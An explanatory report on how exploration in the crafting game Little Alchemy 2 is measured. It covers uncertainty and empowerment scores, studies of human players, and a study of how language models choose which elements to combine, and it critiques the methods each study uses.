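# Uncertainty-driven and empowerment-driven exploration by language models in crafting games

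## What is Little Alchemy 2, and what can it show about exploration?

Little Alchemy 2 is a puzzle game for browsers and phones, released by Jakub Koziol in 2017. A player starts with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combines them two at a time to discover others, from mud and steam to computers and Frankenstein's monster. The game has no levels, time limits or penalties, so nearly everything a player does is exploration, meaning trying things to find out what is possible. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the play of many thousands of people and concluded that they favour elements that can lead to further elements and elements they have seldom used. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) gave language models the same task and reported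 that most models' choices depend on how little an element has been used, and hardly at all on what it could lead to.

### The rules

The player repeatedly combines two elements from the inventory, which holds everything discovered so far. If the game has a recipe for the pair, it adds the result to the inventory permanently. If not, the player loses only that attempt, or trial. An element can be combined with itself (air and air make pressure), and the same pair always gives the same result.

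The game has 720 elements, which make 720 × 721 / 2 = 259,560 possible pairs, counting each element with itself. Brändle and colleagues count 3,452 pairs that work, or about 1.3%. A few elements follow other rules. Time, for example, has no recipe; according to Little Alchemy Wiki's *Elements*, it appears once the inventory reaches 100 elements.

The recipes mostly follow common sense or popular culture. Water and fire make steam, a plant and a tool make a garden, and a turtle and a ninja make a ninja turtle. Players can therefore guess at recipes they haven't seen, which would be impossible if the elements were coloured shapes.

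Human shows how long a chain of recipes can be. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, soup and volcano make life, and life and clay make human. That is four combinations, but the player also has to make the sea, the volcano and the clay. Pocket Gamer's *Little Alchemy 2 human recipe* gives a 13-step route from the starting elements. Sea alone takes four steps (water and water make a puddle, and adding more water makes a pond, a lake and then the sea), and clay takes another four, by way of mud, pressure and stone. CrazyGames' *Little Alchemy 2* has a route that is one step shorter. It makes the soup from earth and sea, and replaces the volcano with energy, which is made from fire and fire, so lava isn't needed. On either route, a player who doesn't know the recipes has no sign that making a pond is progress towards making a human.

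### Why the game gets harder

An inventory of n elements allows n(n+1)/2 pairs: n(n−1)/2 pairs of different elements, plus n pairs of an element with itself. The player starts with 4 elements, which allow 10 pairs. All 10 work, producing dust, energy, land, lava, mist, mud, pressure, puddle, smoke and steam, so a beginner combining these four elements cannot fail without repeating a pair.

This does not last. After those ten discoveries, the player has 14 elements, which can form 105 pairs. According to the Little Alchemy Wiki's list, those pairs can produce only 13 new elements. The number of possible pairs grows to 1,275 with 50 elements and 5,050 with 100.

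The success rate declines because possible pairs grow with the square of the inventory, while working pairs grow more slowly. A player with 100 elements who discovers one more gains 101 new pairs to try. But with 3,452 recipes spread over 720 elements, each element has only nine or ten working partners on average, and the player will not yet own all of those. Pan and colleagues measured the decline with a simulated player who combined elements at random under the real recipes. At each inventory size, they divided the number of working pairs by the number of possible pairs. This success rate starts at 100% and falls as the inventory grows.

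Their curve describes random play, but two real players with 50 elements each can have quite different odds of finding a working pair, depending on which elements they hold. On the official hints page for Little Alchemy 2, the developers name human and plant as items that lead to more discoveries than others, and warn that some items mix with nothing.

Even a pair that works may return an element already in the inventory, because there are nearly five recipes for each element that a player can make. Fire and mist, for example, make air.

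Pan and colleagues infer from the falling success rate that good play late in the game depends on understanding what leads to what, and that trying little-used elements is no longer enough. The first inference does not quite follow, because the falling rate shows only that blind trying takes more attempts per success. A player who could tell working pairs from useless ones, without considering what came afterwards, would also avoid much of this problem.

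### Three ways to choose the next pair

Suppose a player is partway through the game. Their inventory includes life, clay and space, which they discovered recently, and smoke and obsidian, which they made early on and haven't used since. What should they try next?

One strategy is random exploration, which means combining any two elements, such as mud and telescope. It requires no knowledge of the world and no memory of earlier trials, and it sometimes finds something good. Psychologists usually add that people choose more randomly when they are more unsure about their options as a whole.

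A player who explores by uncertainty would instead try smoke with obsidian, because neither has been used yet. The reasoning is that an element used forty times has probably shown most of what it can make, while an unused one may still make something unexpected. The player only needs to count how often each element has been used. This count is only a proxy for uncertainty in the ordinary sense, because a person who has never tried smoke with obsidian may still feel fairly sure that they won't combine.

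The remaining strategy is to explore by empowerment, the number of further elements that a new element can help create. Life and clay make human, which can be combined with other elements to make 83 new ones. Life and space make alien, which leads to only one, the UFO. Each pair adds one element to the inventory, so a player who cared only about the next success would have no reason to prefer either. A player exploring by empowerment would choose life and clay.

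To do so without knowing the recipes, the player has to guess what the pair will produce and how many other elements that product will combine with. As Brändle and colleagues point out, both guesses depend on understanding what the elements are, so a player couldn't make them by counting.

Research on artificial agents uses the word empowerment more broadly, to mean the influence an agent has over its own future. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) illustrates this with an agent moving about a grid. Empowerment is low on slippery ice, where the agent cannot control where it ends up, and high in places where many actions have predictable results. The paper also describes how different kinds of agents tend to fail. Those that seek novelty or information can get stuck on a source of endless, meaningless change, which is known as the "noisy TV problem". Those that seek control often treat their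 model of the world as fixed and neglect how exploring might revise it.

Little Alchemy 2 has no noise of that sort, because a pair that fails once will always fail. The closest thing to a noisy television is the large number of untried pairs that produce nothing. A player who follows only novelty can use up hundreds of trials on them.

You can rarely tell from one move which strategy a player is using. A player who has just made life and immediately combines it with clay may be aiming to make human. But the player could also be choosing life because it is new and little used, or could have picked the pair by chance. To separate the strategies, researchers have to score each possible choice for uncertainty and for empowerment, then see which scores predict a long run of choices.

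### Why the usual laboratory task cannot reveal empowerment

Most research on exploration uses a much simpler task, the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A participant chooses repeatedly among a few options, called arms, each with its own unknown odds of giving a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The difficulty is deciding when to stop sampling the arms and settle for the one that looks best. Computing the ideal policy is intractable, so psychologists have mostly studied which rules of thumb people use. One rule that describes people's behaviour fairly well adds a bonus for arms they have seldom tried.

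Bandits suit the study of uncertainty because payouts vary, so every pull adds a little information about its arm. They cannot be used to study empowerment, because pulling an arm does not change which arms are available. Someone who starts with four arms still has four after a hundred pulls, while ten trials in Little Alchemy 2 can turn four elements into 14. Every choice in a standard bandit leaves the same options open and is therefore equally empowering, so empowerment cannot explain why a participant prefers one arm, and researchers cannot tell from the choices how much a participant values it.

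Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a bandit with changing rewards or states could avoid this problem, but they see another. Bandits are "flat", with few options and no paths to follow, and "blank", in that nothing a person knows about the world helps to predict which arm will give a reward. Little Alchemy 2 differs in both respects. If people do rely on empowerment in ordinary life, researchers could have missed it in decades of bandit experiments, or mistaken it for something simpler.

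Research on language models has the same gap. Pan and colleagues note that earlier studies of how these models explore mostly used bandit tasks. Such studies can show whether a model samples its options sensibly, but not whether it would ever choose an option because of what it leads to.

One weakness of Little Alchemy 2 as a scientific instrument is that a single person designed its recipes, so a player's success depends partly on sharing that person's associations. Brändle and colleagues reply that a separate validation study found the relevant intuitions to be common among players, and that designers generally build games to fit what people already believe. This is a reasonable defense of using the game to test how people explore with shared knowledge, but it applies less to exploration where nobody's prior beliefs help.

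### Language models as players

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue a passage, one piece at a time. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Standard models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, have had no such special training; Pan and colleagues call them traditional models.

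Little Alchemy 2 is easy to present to a language model because everything that matters in the game can be expressed in words. On each trial, the researchers supply the model with the rules, its current inventory and a record of past attempts, and the model replies with the names of two elements. The model can use the record to count how often it has used each element. Its training text contains many facts about clay, seas and living things, which should give it much of the knowledge it needs to judge empowerment.

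That text may also have contained the answers, since the official site for Little Alchemy 2 lists every combination and fan sites repeat them. A large final inventory is therefore weak evidence of foresight, whether the player is a model or a person who can look up the combinations.

The rest of this report covers which strategy fits a language model's play and what that fit would tell us. If a model's choices followed only the usage counts, it would be exploring much as a good bandit player does, without using most of its knowledge of the world. If they followed empowerment, the model would at least be behaving as though it took the future into account. It might not actually do so, because a fitted strategy only describes a pattern in choices. The same pattern could come from weighing what each discovery might lead to, from a good sense of which pairs work, or from remembering the recipes.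 An explanation of what motivates human players does not apply to a model just because the same equation fits both. People choose to play and stop when they are bored, whereas a model plays because a researcher has prompted it to.

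## How are uncertainty and empowerment measured from a player's choices?

A record of past trials is enough to score a player's options for uncertainty. Empowerment is harder to score because it depends on what the player expects a combination to lead to, which nobody can observe directly.

### Scoring uncertainty

Brändle and colleagues score the uncertainty of an element as

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

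where T is the number of trials so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. Pan and colleagues use the same formula for language models.

Suppose a player has made 100 trials. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so an element the player has never used scores √4.61, or 2.15. An element used three times scores √(4.61/4), or 1.07, and one used 24 times scores √(4.61/25), or 0.43. The score falls fastest at first, by 1.07 over the first three uses and by only 0.64 over the next 21.

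T is the same for every element on a given trial, so it doesn't change which element scores highest, but it widens the gaps between scores as the game goes on. An unused element scores 1.52 after ten trials and 2.63 after 1,000. The bonus for seldom-tried arms in bandit tasks can take much the same form.

A pair's uncertainty is the sum of its two elements' scores. If the player has used neither smoke nor obsidian in 100 trials, the pair scores 4.29. Adding the scores can rank pairs oddly. Also after 100 trials, an unused element paired with one used 24 times scores 2.58, higher than the 2.15 for two elements used three times each, even though the player has already seen much of what the heavily used element does.

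The formula also ignores whether the player has already tried the pair. If smoke and obsidian fail together, each now has one use, and the pair still scores about 3.0. A player who strictly followed the formula might well try it again, although the result cannot change. Brändle and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding their simulated players to repeat a pair and removing repeated trials from the human data. The omission matters more for language models, which do repeat failed pairs.

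### Counting what an element leads to

To measure empowerment, Brändle and colleagues start from the game's real recipes, which they call the game tree. An element's score is the number of different elements it can help to make, which is 83 for human and 1 for alien. A pair takes the score of the element it produces, or 0 if it produces nothing.

This count includes only products that are one step away. An element whose only use was to make human would score 1, the same as alien, even though a player who had it would be one trial away from human and its 83 products. The count also doesn't depend on the player's inventory. Human scores 83 even if the player has none of the partners it needs, or has already made all of its products in other ways.

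A simulated player with access to every recipe can use these numbers directly. They describe real players less well, because a beginner has at best a hunch, such as that people are involved in more things than aliens are. To test whether hunches like this guide people's choices, Brändle and colleagues needed to estimate what a player would expect from each pair, but asking players about every pair was not feasible.

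### Estimating what a player would expect

They trained two neural networks instead. A neural network is a program that learns from examples to predict an output from an input. One of these networks predicts whether a pair will work, and the other predicts what the pair will make. A formula then combines their predictions, which Pan and colleagues write out in full. In slightly plainer notation, the estimated empowerment of combining A with B is

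E(A, B) = P(A and B work) × Σ [P(the result is i) × E(i)]

The sum runs over all 720 elements, and E(i) is the empowerment of element i. The estimate multiplies the chance that the pair combines successfully by the average empowerment of the elements it might produce.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose combining life and clay has a 75% chance of working. If it works, the result has a 50% chance of being human (empowerment 80), a 30% chance of being a statue (empowerment 10) and a 20% chance of being pottery (empowerment 5). The weighted sum is 40 + 3 + 1 = 44, so the pair's estimated empowerment is 0.75 × 44 = 33. Now suppose combining life and space has a 50% chance of working, and the result would have a 60% chance of being an alien (empowerment 2) and a 40% chance of being a star (empowerment 12). The weighted sum is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, so this pair's estimated empowerment is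 0.5 × 6 = 3.

The formula multiplies the chance of making an element by that element's value, so a pair that is certain to make an element worth 8 scores the same as a pair with a one-in-ten chance of making one worth 80. A pair can therefore score well partly because it is likely to work, which matters for interpreting the weights.

Brändle and colleagues represented each element by a word vector, a list of 300 numbers that a program called fastText had derived from how the word is used in English Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for pond is probably close to the one for lake. For each pair of elements, the researchers joined the two vectors end to end and fed the resulting 600 numbers to both networks. The network that predicts success has one hidden layer between its input and output. The network that predicts the result has two, and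 it gives each of the 720 elements a probability based on how closely the element's word vector matches the network's prediction.

The E(i) in the formula is also based on these predictions, not on the true count. To estimate the empowerment of the element "human", for instance, the researchers took every pair containing it that the first network gave at least a 50% chance of working, and counted the distinct elements those pairs would make.

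A network trained on every recipe could memorize the answers. To prevent this, Brändle and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained repeatedly with a different part held out each time, and scored each pair only with a network trained without it. The estimate for life and clay is therefore a prediction from other combinations.

The elements' estimated empowerment correlates with their true empowerment at r = 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates therefore account for about 69% of the variation in true empowerment (0.83² ≈ 0.69). This correlation is more informative than the networks' raw accuracy because only about 1.3% of pairs work, so a useless network that rejected every pair would still be right about 98.7% of the time.

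The estimates may not match what players believe, even though they closely match the true recipes. Cross-validation withheld pairs but not elements, so when a network scored life and clay, it had already trained on most of the other pairs that contain life and on many that contain human. It could learn that human is productive in this game, which a beginner could only guess. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates still derive from the true game tree, but report that the predictions matched people's intuitions in additional experiments. Their model also stays fixed throughout a game, whereas a person who has seen space fail to combine with a dozen other elements may come to expect less of it.

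The estimates are an even less direct measure of what a language model expects, because they come from word vectors and this game's recipes and may differ from the associations that a much larger model has learned. A model that chose pairs based on sensible but different expectations about what they lead to would get an empowerment weight that understated its foresight.

### What the count leaves out of empowerment

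Brändle and colleagues take the term empowerment from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who in 2005 gave it a definition based on information theory. On that definition, an agent's empowerment in a state s is

max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much you learn about the next state by being told the action. The "max over p(a)" means that the agent chooses its actions with the probabilities that make I largest. The result is usually given in bits. A longer-range version replaces the single action with a sequence of actions.

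If an agent on a grid can move in four directions, and each move reliably takes it to a different square, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. On perfectly slippery ice, of the kind *From Curiosity to Competence* uses as an example, every move might send the agent to one of the four squares at random. The agent can still reach four squares, but its choice of move doesn't affect which one it reaches, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

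This definition applies to Little Alchemy 2 if we treat the player's inventory as the state. At the start, ten pairs lead to ten different new inventories, so the player's one-step empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. After making those ten discoveries, the player can create one of 13 new elements or choose a pair that changes nothing, which gives 14 outcomes and an empowerment of 3.8 bits. The player has many more pairs to choose from but only slightly more influence over the next state, because most of the additional pairs leave the inventory unchanged.

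The element count does not distinguish a dependable result from a lucky one. This doesn't matter in Little Alchemy 2, where the same pair always gives the same result. It would be a serious problem in a game like the icy grid, because counting reachable squares would give ice as high a score as firm ground.

The count also leaves out the player's current situation. Under the information-theoretic definition, empowerment depends on the player's whole state, so the value of making "human" depends on which partners the player has and which products are still undiscovered. The count gives "human" a fixed number, so a player who sensibly waited for the right partners before making it could appear indifferent to empowerment.

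Finally, each additional outcome raises the count by the same amount but raises the logarithm by less than the one before. If the player with 14 possible outcomes gained 83 more, empowerment would rise by 2.8 bits, from 3.8 to 6.6. Gaining a single outcome would add about 0.1 bits. The larger increase is 28 times the smaller one on the logarithmic scale, compared with 83 times on the count.

The count is still a reasonable measure of whether a player favours productive elements. It is much easier to compute than the older definition of empowerment, and it fits the ordinary idea of doing things that let you do more things. But a high weight on the count is evidence only of that preference, not of the broader drive to control one's future that the older definition describes.

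### From scores to weights

Brändle and colleagues compared the uncertainty and empowerment scores of each chosen pair with those of one alternative, drawn at random from the pairs the player could have made at that moment. Comparing it with every alternative would become unwieldy as the inventory grows, since a player with 100 elements turns down 5,049 other pairs on every trial.

Suppose that on trial 100 a player chooses life and clay, having used each three times, and the random alternative is smoke and obsidian, both unused. Life and clay have an uncertainty of 2.15 and, using the invented figures above, an estimated empowerment of 33. Smoke and obsidian have an uncertainty of 4.29 and an estimated empowerment that we will assume is 1. The researchers subtract the alternative's scores from the chosen pair's, which gives +32 for empowerment and about −2.1 for uncertainty. This trial suggests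 that the player seeks empowerment and does not seek uncertainty, though the next trial may suggest the opposite.

Brändle and colleagues then ran a logistic regression on these differences across the whole dataset of nearly 4.7 million trials. A logistic regression predicts which of two things will happen, here which of the two pairs the player chose. It looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable when

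log odds of choosing the pair = (empowerment weight × empowerment difference) + (uncertainty weight × uncertainty difference)

The full model also included the trial number and its interactions with the two scores, to account for some people playing much longer than others. It was a mixed-effects regression, so it estimated weights for the group while allowing for differences between players.

A weight of zero means that the score does not help predict the choice once the other predictors are taken into account. A positive weight means that players tend to choose the pair with the higher score. For people, the weight for empowerment was 0.38. Each one-unit advantage in empowerment therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a pair by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of 0.38, which is 1.46. If two pairs are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage raises the chance of choosing the pair with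 more empowerment from 50% to 59%, and a two-unit advantage raises it to 68%.

The size of this effect depends on what one unit means, which Brändle and colleagues do not say in their article. One unit might be one more element that the product could lead to. If they standardised the scores, it would be one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores typically vary.

Standardised scores, or something similar, are much more plausible. With unscaled scores, the difference of 32 in the example would multiply the odds by e^(0.38 × 32), or about 190,000. Players would then almost never choose a poor pair over a promising one, but people are much less consistent than that. Brändle and colleagues also compare the empowerment weight with the uncertainty weight and conclude that empowerment has the larger effect. This comparison makes sense only if the two scores are on a common scale, because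 otherwise measuring empowerment in tens of elements instead of single elements would make its weight ten times as large.

With millions of trials, even a tiny preference will be highly statistically significant, so the size of the weight is more informative than the p-value.

The choice of alternative also affects the empowerment weight. By the middle of the game, most random pairs produce nothing, and their estimated empowerment is close to zero. A player who only avoided hopeless pairs, such as mud and telescope, would usually choose pairs with higher estimated empowerment than the alternative, and would get a positive empowerment weight without thinking about the future. The basic regression cannot rule out that players are only trying to make successful combinations, so Brändle and colleagues ran further analyses to test this explanation.

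### How the language-model study differs

Pan and colleagues reused the uncertainty formula and the neural-network estimates, but their regression predicted whether each element was chosen instead of comparing pairs. A model with 50 elements that combines two different ones leaves 48 unchosen, so they randomly sampled as many unchosen elements as chosen ones. The predictors were the element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the trial number. They let the weights vary between runs to get estimates for each run.

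Scoring single elements instead of pairs changes what the empowerment weight measures. When a person combines life and clay, Brändle and colleagues score the choice by the estimated empowerment of the pair's predicted result, probably the element human. An analysis of single elements uses the empowerment of life and clay themselves. Its weight reflects whether a player uses productive ingredients, but not whether the player sees that two modest ingredients would make a very productive result. A player might make human because it expects human to be productive, and the weights would reflect almost none of this until the player started using human as an ingredient.

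Predicting single elements also ignores how well they fit together. Life may combine well with clay and badly with telescope, but the regression gives life the same score in both cases. Much of a language model's knowledge of the world concerns such relations, and the method cannot capture it.

Pan and colleagues also changed the empowerment scores during play. When a combination produces something new, they multiply the scores of its two ingredients by an increase factor. When a combination fails, they multiply the scores by a decrease factor, which lowers them slightly. When a model repeats a combination that has already succeeded, the scores stay the same. This makes sense because a player should learn from experience, and the fixed scores that Brändle and colleagues used don't account for learning.

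Pan and colleagues do not give values for the two factors, which could affect the scores considerably. If an element's score starts at 20 and the factors are 1.1 and 0.95, the score would be 32 after five successes, or 7 after 20 failures and no successes. With factors of 1.01 and 0.99, those scores would be 21 and 16, and the updating would hardly matter. If the real factors are closer to the first pair, an element's score depends heavily on its record of success, and the empowerment weight partly measures whether a model returns to elements that have worked before.

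The updating could also lower the weights of models that play badly. Suppose a model keeps trying the same few elements and failing. Each failure lowers those elements' empowerment scores, so the model ends up choosing elements with low empowerment, and the regression gives empowerment a low weight. That weight would reflect the model's repetition and would be weak evidence of whether it considers what an element might lead to. Each failure also lowers the element's uncertainty score, so the two scores tend to fall together and their effects are harder to separate in the regression.

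It is unclear which kind of regression Pan and colleagues used, because they call it a generalized linear mixed-effects model in their methods and a linear one in their results. For a yes-or-no choice, a generalized linear model would normally be a logistic regression, with weights that act on the log odds as before. In a plain linear model, the weights would be changes in probability. Logistic regression is more likely, because they report that raising the temperature (the setting for how random a model's choice of words is) by one unit adds 2.9 to the uncertainty weight. In a linear model, that would add 290 percentage points to the chance of choosing an element for each unit of uncertainty, which is impossible over any ordinary range of scores.

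Because of these differences, weights from the two studies cannot be compared. The weight of 0.38 for people in Brändle and colleagues' regression cannot be used to judge whether a language model's weight in the later study is high or low. Judging that requires the weights for people that Pan and colleagues plot alongside the models' weights.

### Why random play can look like uncertainty

Researchers can test a method like this by model recovery. They simulate players who follow a known strategy, analyse the choices as if they came from real players, and check whether the analysis identifies the right strategy. When Brändle and colleagues did this, they could not fully distinguish uncertainty-driven exploration from random exploration. They are therefore cautious about the positive uncertainty weight they found for people, and conclude that empowerment was the main influence.

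One reason for the confusion may be that uncertainty scores become nearly equal once a player has used most elements several times. After 100 trials, for example, an element used eight times scores 0.72 and one used ten times scores 0.65. Brändle and colleagues' simulated players choose by a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each pair proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If such a player could combine either of those two elements with the same partner, it would choose the less-used one about 52% of the time, and it would take a great many trials to distinguish this from random choice.

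The ban on repeated pairs may add to the problem. A player with 14 elements who picks at random from the untried pairs will choose an unused element more often than one already tried with ten partners, because the unused element appears in 14 of those pairs and the other in only four. If the random alternatives in the regression include pairs that the player has already tried, this alone would produce a positive uncertainty weight. A preference for new elements could have the same effect, because a newly discovered element has never been used and so has the highest possible uncertainty score.

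Random choice causes a different problem in the language-model study, where repeats are common. A model that keeps returning to the same few elements will have a negative uncertainty weight, because it chooses the elements it has used most. Making its choices more random spreads them over the inventory and moves the weight up towards zero, even if the choices don't depend on how often each element has been used. Pan and colleagues found that uncertainty weights rose with temperature and describe this as greater reliance on uncertainty-driven strategies, but randomness alone could cause such a rise. A weight well above zero would be harder to explain by randomness, since a model choosing purely at random would not favor less-used elements.

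## Which strategy explains how people play?

A mixture of the two strategies describes people's choices best, with empowerment the larger part. Brändle and colleagues concluded this from what players do with an element they have just made, when they stop playing, and which pairs they choose. However, a player who only wanted the next combination to work would behave in much the same way in all three respects.

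### The players

The data cover 29,493 unpaid people who started playing Little Alchemy 2 between 1 and 21 June 2019. Brändle and colleagues removed repeated trials, which left 4,691,033. The average player made 158 trials and discovered 51 elements. Pan and colleagues later used these players as the human baseline for language models.

The number of trials varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of 695, more than four times the mean. Only 563 people, fewer than 2%, went past 1,000 trials, but they made at least 12% of all trials in the dataset. Sixteen went past 10,000. Only about one player in nine collected more than 100 elements, and nine people found all 720.

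The records contain the order in which each person tried combinations, but not whether the person was following a guide.

### New elements, and the decision to stop

Players very often use an element on the trial right after they make it. Brändle and colleagues found that they do this more for elements that lead to more new elements under the game's real recipes. The weight for empowerment was 0.47 for players and 0.04 for simulated random play, the latter not significantly different from zero. A general habit of using whatever was just made could not produce this difference, because it would apply equally to the elements "alien" and "human".

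However, a player who cared only about succeeding on the next trial would also have good reason to start using human at once, because it combines with far more things than alien does.

Players' decisions to keep playing provide evidence separate from their choices between pairs. For each trial, Brändle and colleagues used the previous two trials to predict whether the player would continue. The empowerment of recently made elements had a weight of 0.41, so players were more likely to continue after making something productive. Recent success had a weight of −0.31, so players were less likely to continue after it. Both results held when the researchers controlled for the number of trials and the size of the inventory, and when they looked back over one to five trials.

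The negative weight for success is surprising. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to "end on a high", so they stop soon after finding an element that can't be used to make others, rather than after a run of failures. For example, a player may quit satisfied after making alien but has a reason to continue after making human, which can be used to make more elements.

This fits a desire for empowerment better than a desire for success alone. But a player who has just made "human" can expect the next several trials to go well, and may keep playing for those successes. Players may also find "human" more exciting to make.

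### Which pairs players choose

The main evidence comes from a regression that compares each chosen pair with a random alternative. The best-fitting model included both strategies, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. If two pairs are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in empowerment raises the chance of choosing a pair from 50% to about 59%, and the same advantage in uncertainty raises it to about 55%. A direct test of the difference also favoured empowerment. The uncertainty weight is less reliable because the method cannot fully separate uncertainty from random choice.

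### Why two simulated players beat people

Brändle and colleagues also wrote four programs to play the game, and ran each one 1,000 times, with 200 trials per run. The random player picked any two elements from its inventory. The uncertainty player favoured elements it had used less, and the empowerment player favoured pairs whose results lead to many other elements. The oracle always chose a pair that would make a new element.

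People did better than the random and uncertainty players and worse than the empowerment player and the oracle. The uncertainty player was only slightly better than the random one, so keeping count of what you have used does not help much in this game.

The empowerment player and the oracle won because they had the recipes, which let them avoid pairs that fail. A person has to guess which pairs will fail. The result therefore mainly shows the value of knowing the recipes and is not evidence that foresight makes people play well.

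The oracle knows every recipe and considers only the next discovery. It gains an element on every trial and finishes 200 trials with 204 elements, counting the four it started with, which is the most any player could reach. A player who knows the recipes therefore doesn't need to consider empowerment in a game of that length. Empowerment may still help a player who doesn't know them, because an element that combines with many others makes later guesses more likely to succeed.

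People's performance fell between the two groups, so Brändle and colleagues think it conceivable that people use a mixed strategy. Performance alone is weak evidence for this, because a player who followed only empowerment but had patchy knowledge of which items combine would also score between the two groups, as would a player who only looked for pairs that work.

### Do players only want combinations that work?

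On the success-only account, players try to pick pairs that will combine, without considering what they can do with the result. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that this account describes people's play well. Because the success-only and empowerment accounts predict many of the same choices, they ran two further analyses to distinguish between them.

The first changed how they picked the random alternative. If the player's pair worked, they compared it with another pair that worked, and if it failed, with another that failed. Suppose a player combines life and clay to make human. The alternative might have been a hopeless pair such as mud and telescope in the original regression, but in the matched analysis it might be life and space, which makes alien. The player's pair and the matched alternative both work, so a player who could tell which pairs work, and cared about nothing else, would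 be indifferent between them.

In this analysis, the researchers scored pairs using the real recipes. When both pairs fail, both have an empowerment of zero, so only the successful trials can reveal a preference. The empowerment weight was 0.08. It fell to 0.07 when they added uncertainty to the regression, and to 0.06 when they added recency instead.

However, matching pairs by outcome does not control for what players expected, because one of two successful pairs may have looked far more promising beforehand. If productive elements tend to have more obvious recipes, players who only want to succeed will still choose them more often, and this will look like empowerment in the matched analysis.

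The second analysis deals with expectations more directly. Brändle and colleagues trained a new network on the empowerment of successful combinations only, so that its estimates no longer included the chance of success. They put these estimates into a regression with the original network's prediction of whether each pair would work. The empowerment weight was 0.12, and 0.13 when they also controlled for either uncertainty or recency.

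The weakness here is that a network's prediction only approximates a player's. Many people know stories in which a god shapes the first human from clay, and they may feel surer than a network trained on word vectors that "life" and "clay" will combine. If so, the regression underestimates how likely the pair looked to them, and it may attribute some of the effect of their confidence to the high empowerment of "human".

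The weight is 0.08 in the matched analysis and 0.12 in the separately trained model, about a fifth and a third of the original 0.38. With a weight of 0.08, a one-unit advantage in empowerment raises the chance of choosing a pair from 50% to 52%, and with 0.12, to 53%. The three weights are not strictly comparable because the researchers calculated empowerment differently each time, so one unit may not mean the same thing. But the drop is large enough to suggest that much of the original effect came from players avoiding pairs that looked hopeless.

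Players probably do have a slight preference for elements that lead to further elements, since the two analyses have different weaknesses and both find it. An account based only on whether pairs work does not predict this preference. The evidence supports a modest preference for productive elements on top of a stronger preference for pairs that work, which is a weaker claim than the headline weights suggest.

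Even that modest preference might have another source. Brändle and colleagues point out that players may set themselves goals, and that someone trying to make a solar cell will take a different path from someone trying to make chicken soup. People might want to make a human, a plant or a tool for its own sake, and these elements are also productive. A player who made a human because humans are interesting would get a positive empowerment weight without valuing later options. The researchers also mention that players may choose trials that teach them more about how the game works in general.

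Later work has added another candidate, learning progress, which is the sense of getting better at something. In *Understanding Fun* (2025), a talk at the IMOL workshop on intrinsically motivated learning, Brändle described a study of players' preferences in three large video game datasets. The study found signs that people are drawn to learning progress, along with two other factors.

### The pull of recently used elements

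Recency, or how recently a player has used an element, has the largest weight in the study, ahead of both strategies. For each element, Brändle and colleagues divide the number of trials since its last use by the total number of trials so far. They add the scores of the two elements and negate the sum, so a higher value means more recent use.

Suppose that on trial 100 a player last used life one trial ago and clay 39 trials ago. The pair scores −(0.01 + 0.39), or −0.40. Smoke and obsidian, last used 90 and 80 trials ago, score −1.70. The weight for recency was 1.76, so players strongly preferred pairs like life and clay. One extra unit of recency multiplies the odds of a choice by 5.8, compared with 1.46 for one unit of empowerment. This comparison again depends on how the researchers scaled the scores.

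Some of this comes from the design of the game. When a combination fails, its two elements stay in the play area, and the easiest next move is to drop something else onto one of them. Brändle and colleagues checked this with Tiny Alchemy, a version they built without a play area. The weight there was 0.68, much lower but still clearly positive. Tiny Alchemy also had fewer elements and its players were paid, so removing the play area may not account for the whole drop.

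Recency and uncertainty can both describe the same player, even though recency favours elements the player has just used and uncertainty favours elements the player has used little. For example, a player might make an element, combine it with five other elements in a row and then abandon it. During that run, the element is both recently used and little used.

Adding recency to the original regression left the empowerment weight almost unchanged, at 0.40, so recency doesn't explain the preference for empowerment. Recency does qualify the claim that empowerment mostly drives people's play, because that claim compares empowerment only with uncertainty. Knowing what a player used on their last move would help a great deal in predicting the next one.

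### Taking the meaning out of the game

If players judge empowerment from what they know about the world, the effect should disappear when that knowledge is useless. To test this, Brändle and colleagues cut Little Alchemy 1, the predecessor of Little Alchemy 2, from 540 elements to 345 and built two games from its recipes. Tiny Alchemy has ordinary names and pictures. Tiny Pixels has the same recipes, but the researchers scrambled the pixels of every picture and replaced the names with uninformative ones such as Fold, Vode and Froint.

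The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid players 10 cents for each element they discovered and let them play for as long as they liked, up to two hours.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average trials | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements | 89 | 28 |
| Choice of pair: empowerment weight | 0.30 | −0.05 |
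| Choice of pair: uncertainty weight | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Immediate use of new elements: empowerment weight | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Decision to continue: empowerment weight | 0.64 | 0.27 (not significant) |

In Tiny Alchemy, the pattern resembles that of the original game. In Tiny Pixels, the preference for empowering pairs is gone. Its weight of −0.05 is slightly but significantly below zero, which Brändle and colleagues treat as an absence of evidence for empowerment. The result for continuing to play is less clear because the estimate of 0.27 is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

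Since the recipes are identical, the difference must come from what players can recognise. Players can guess that a plant will be useful, but they can't guess this about Froint. Tiny Pixels players could have learned from experience which elements were productive and begun to favour them. The weights show no sign of this, but these players also had less time to learn, because they stopped after about a third as many trials.

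Without the names, players could no longer guess what a new element would lead to or which pairs would work. The empowerment weight would therefore have collapsed even if players had only ever wanted successful combinations. Tiny Pixels shows that prior knowledge guides people's choices in this game, but it does not help decide between empowerment and the success-only account.

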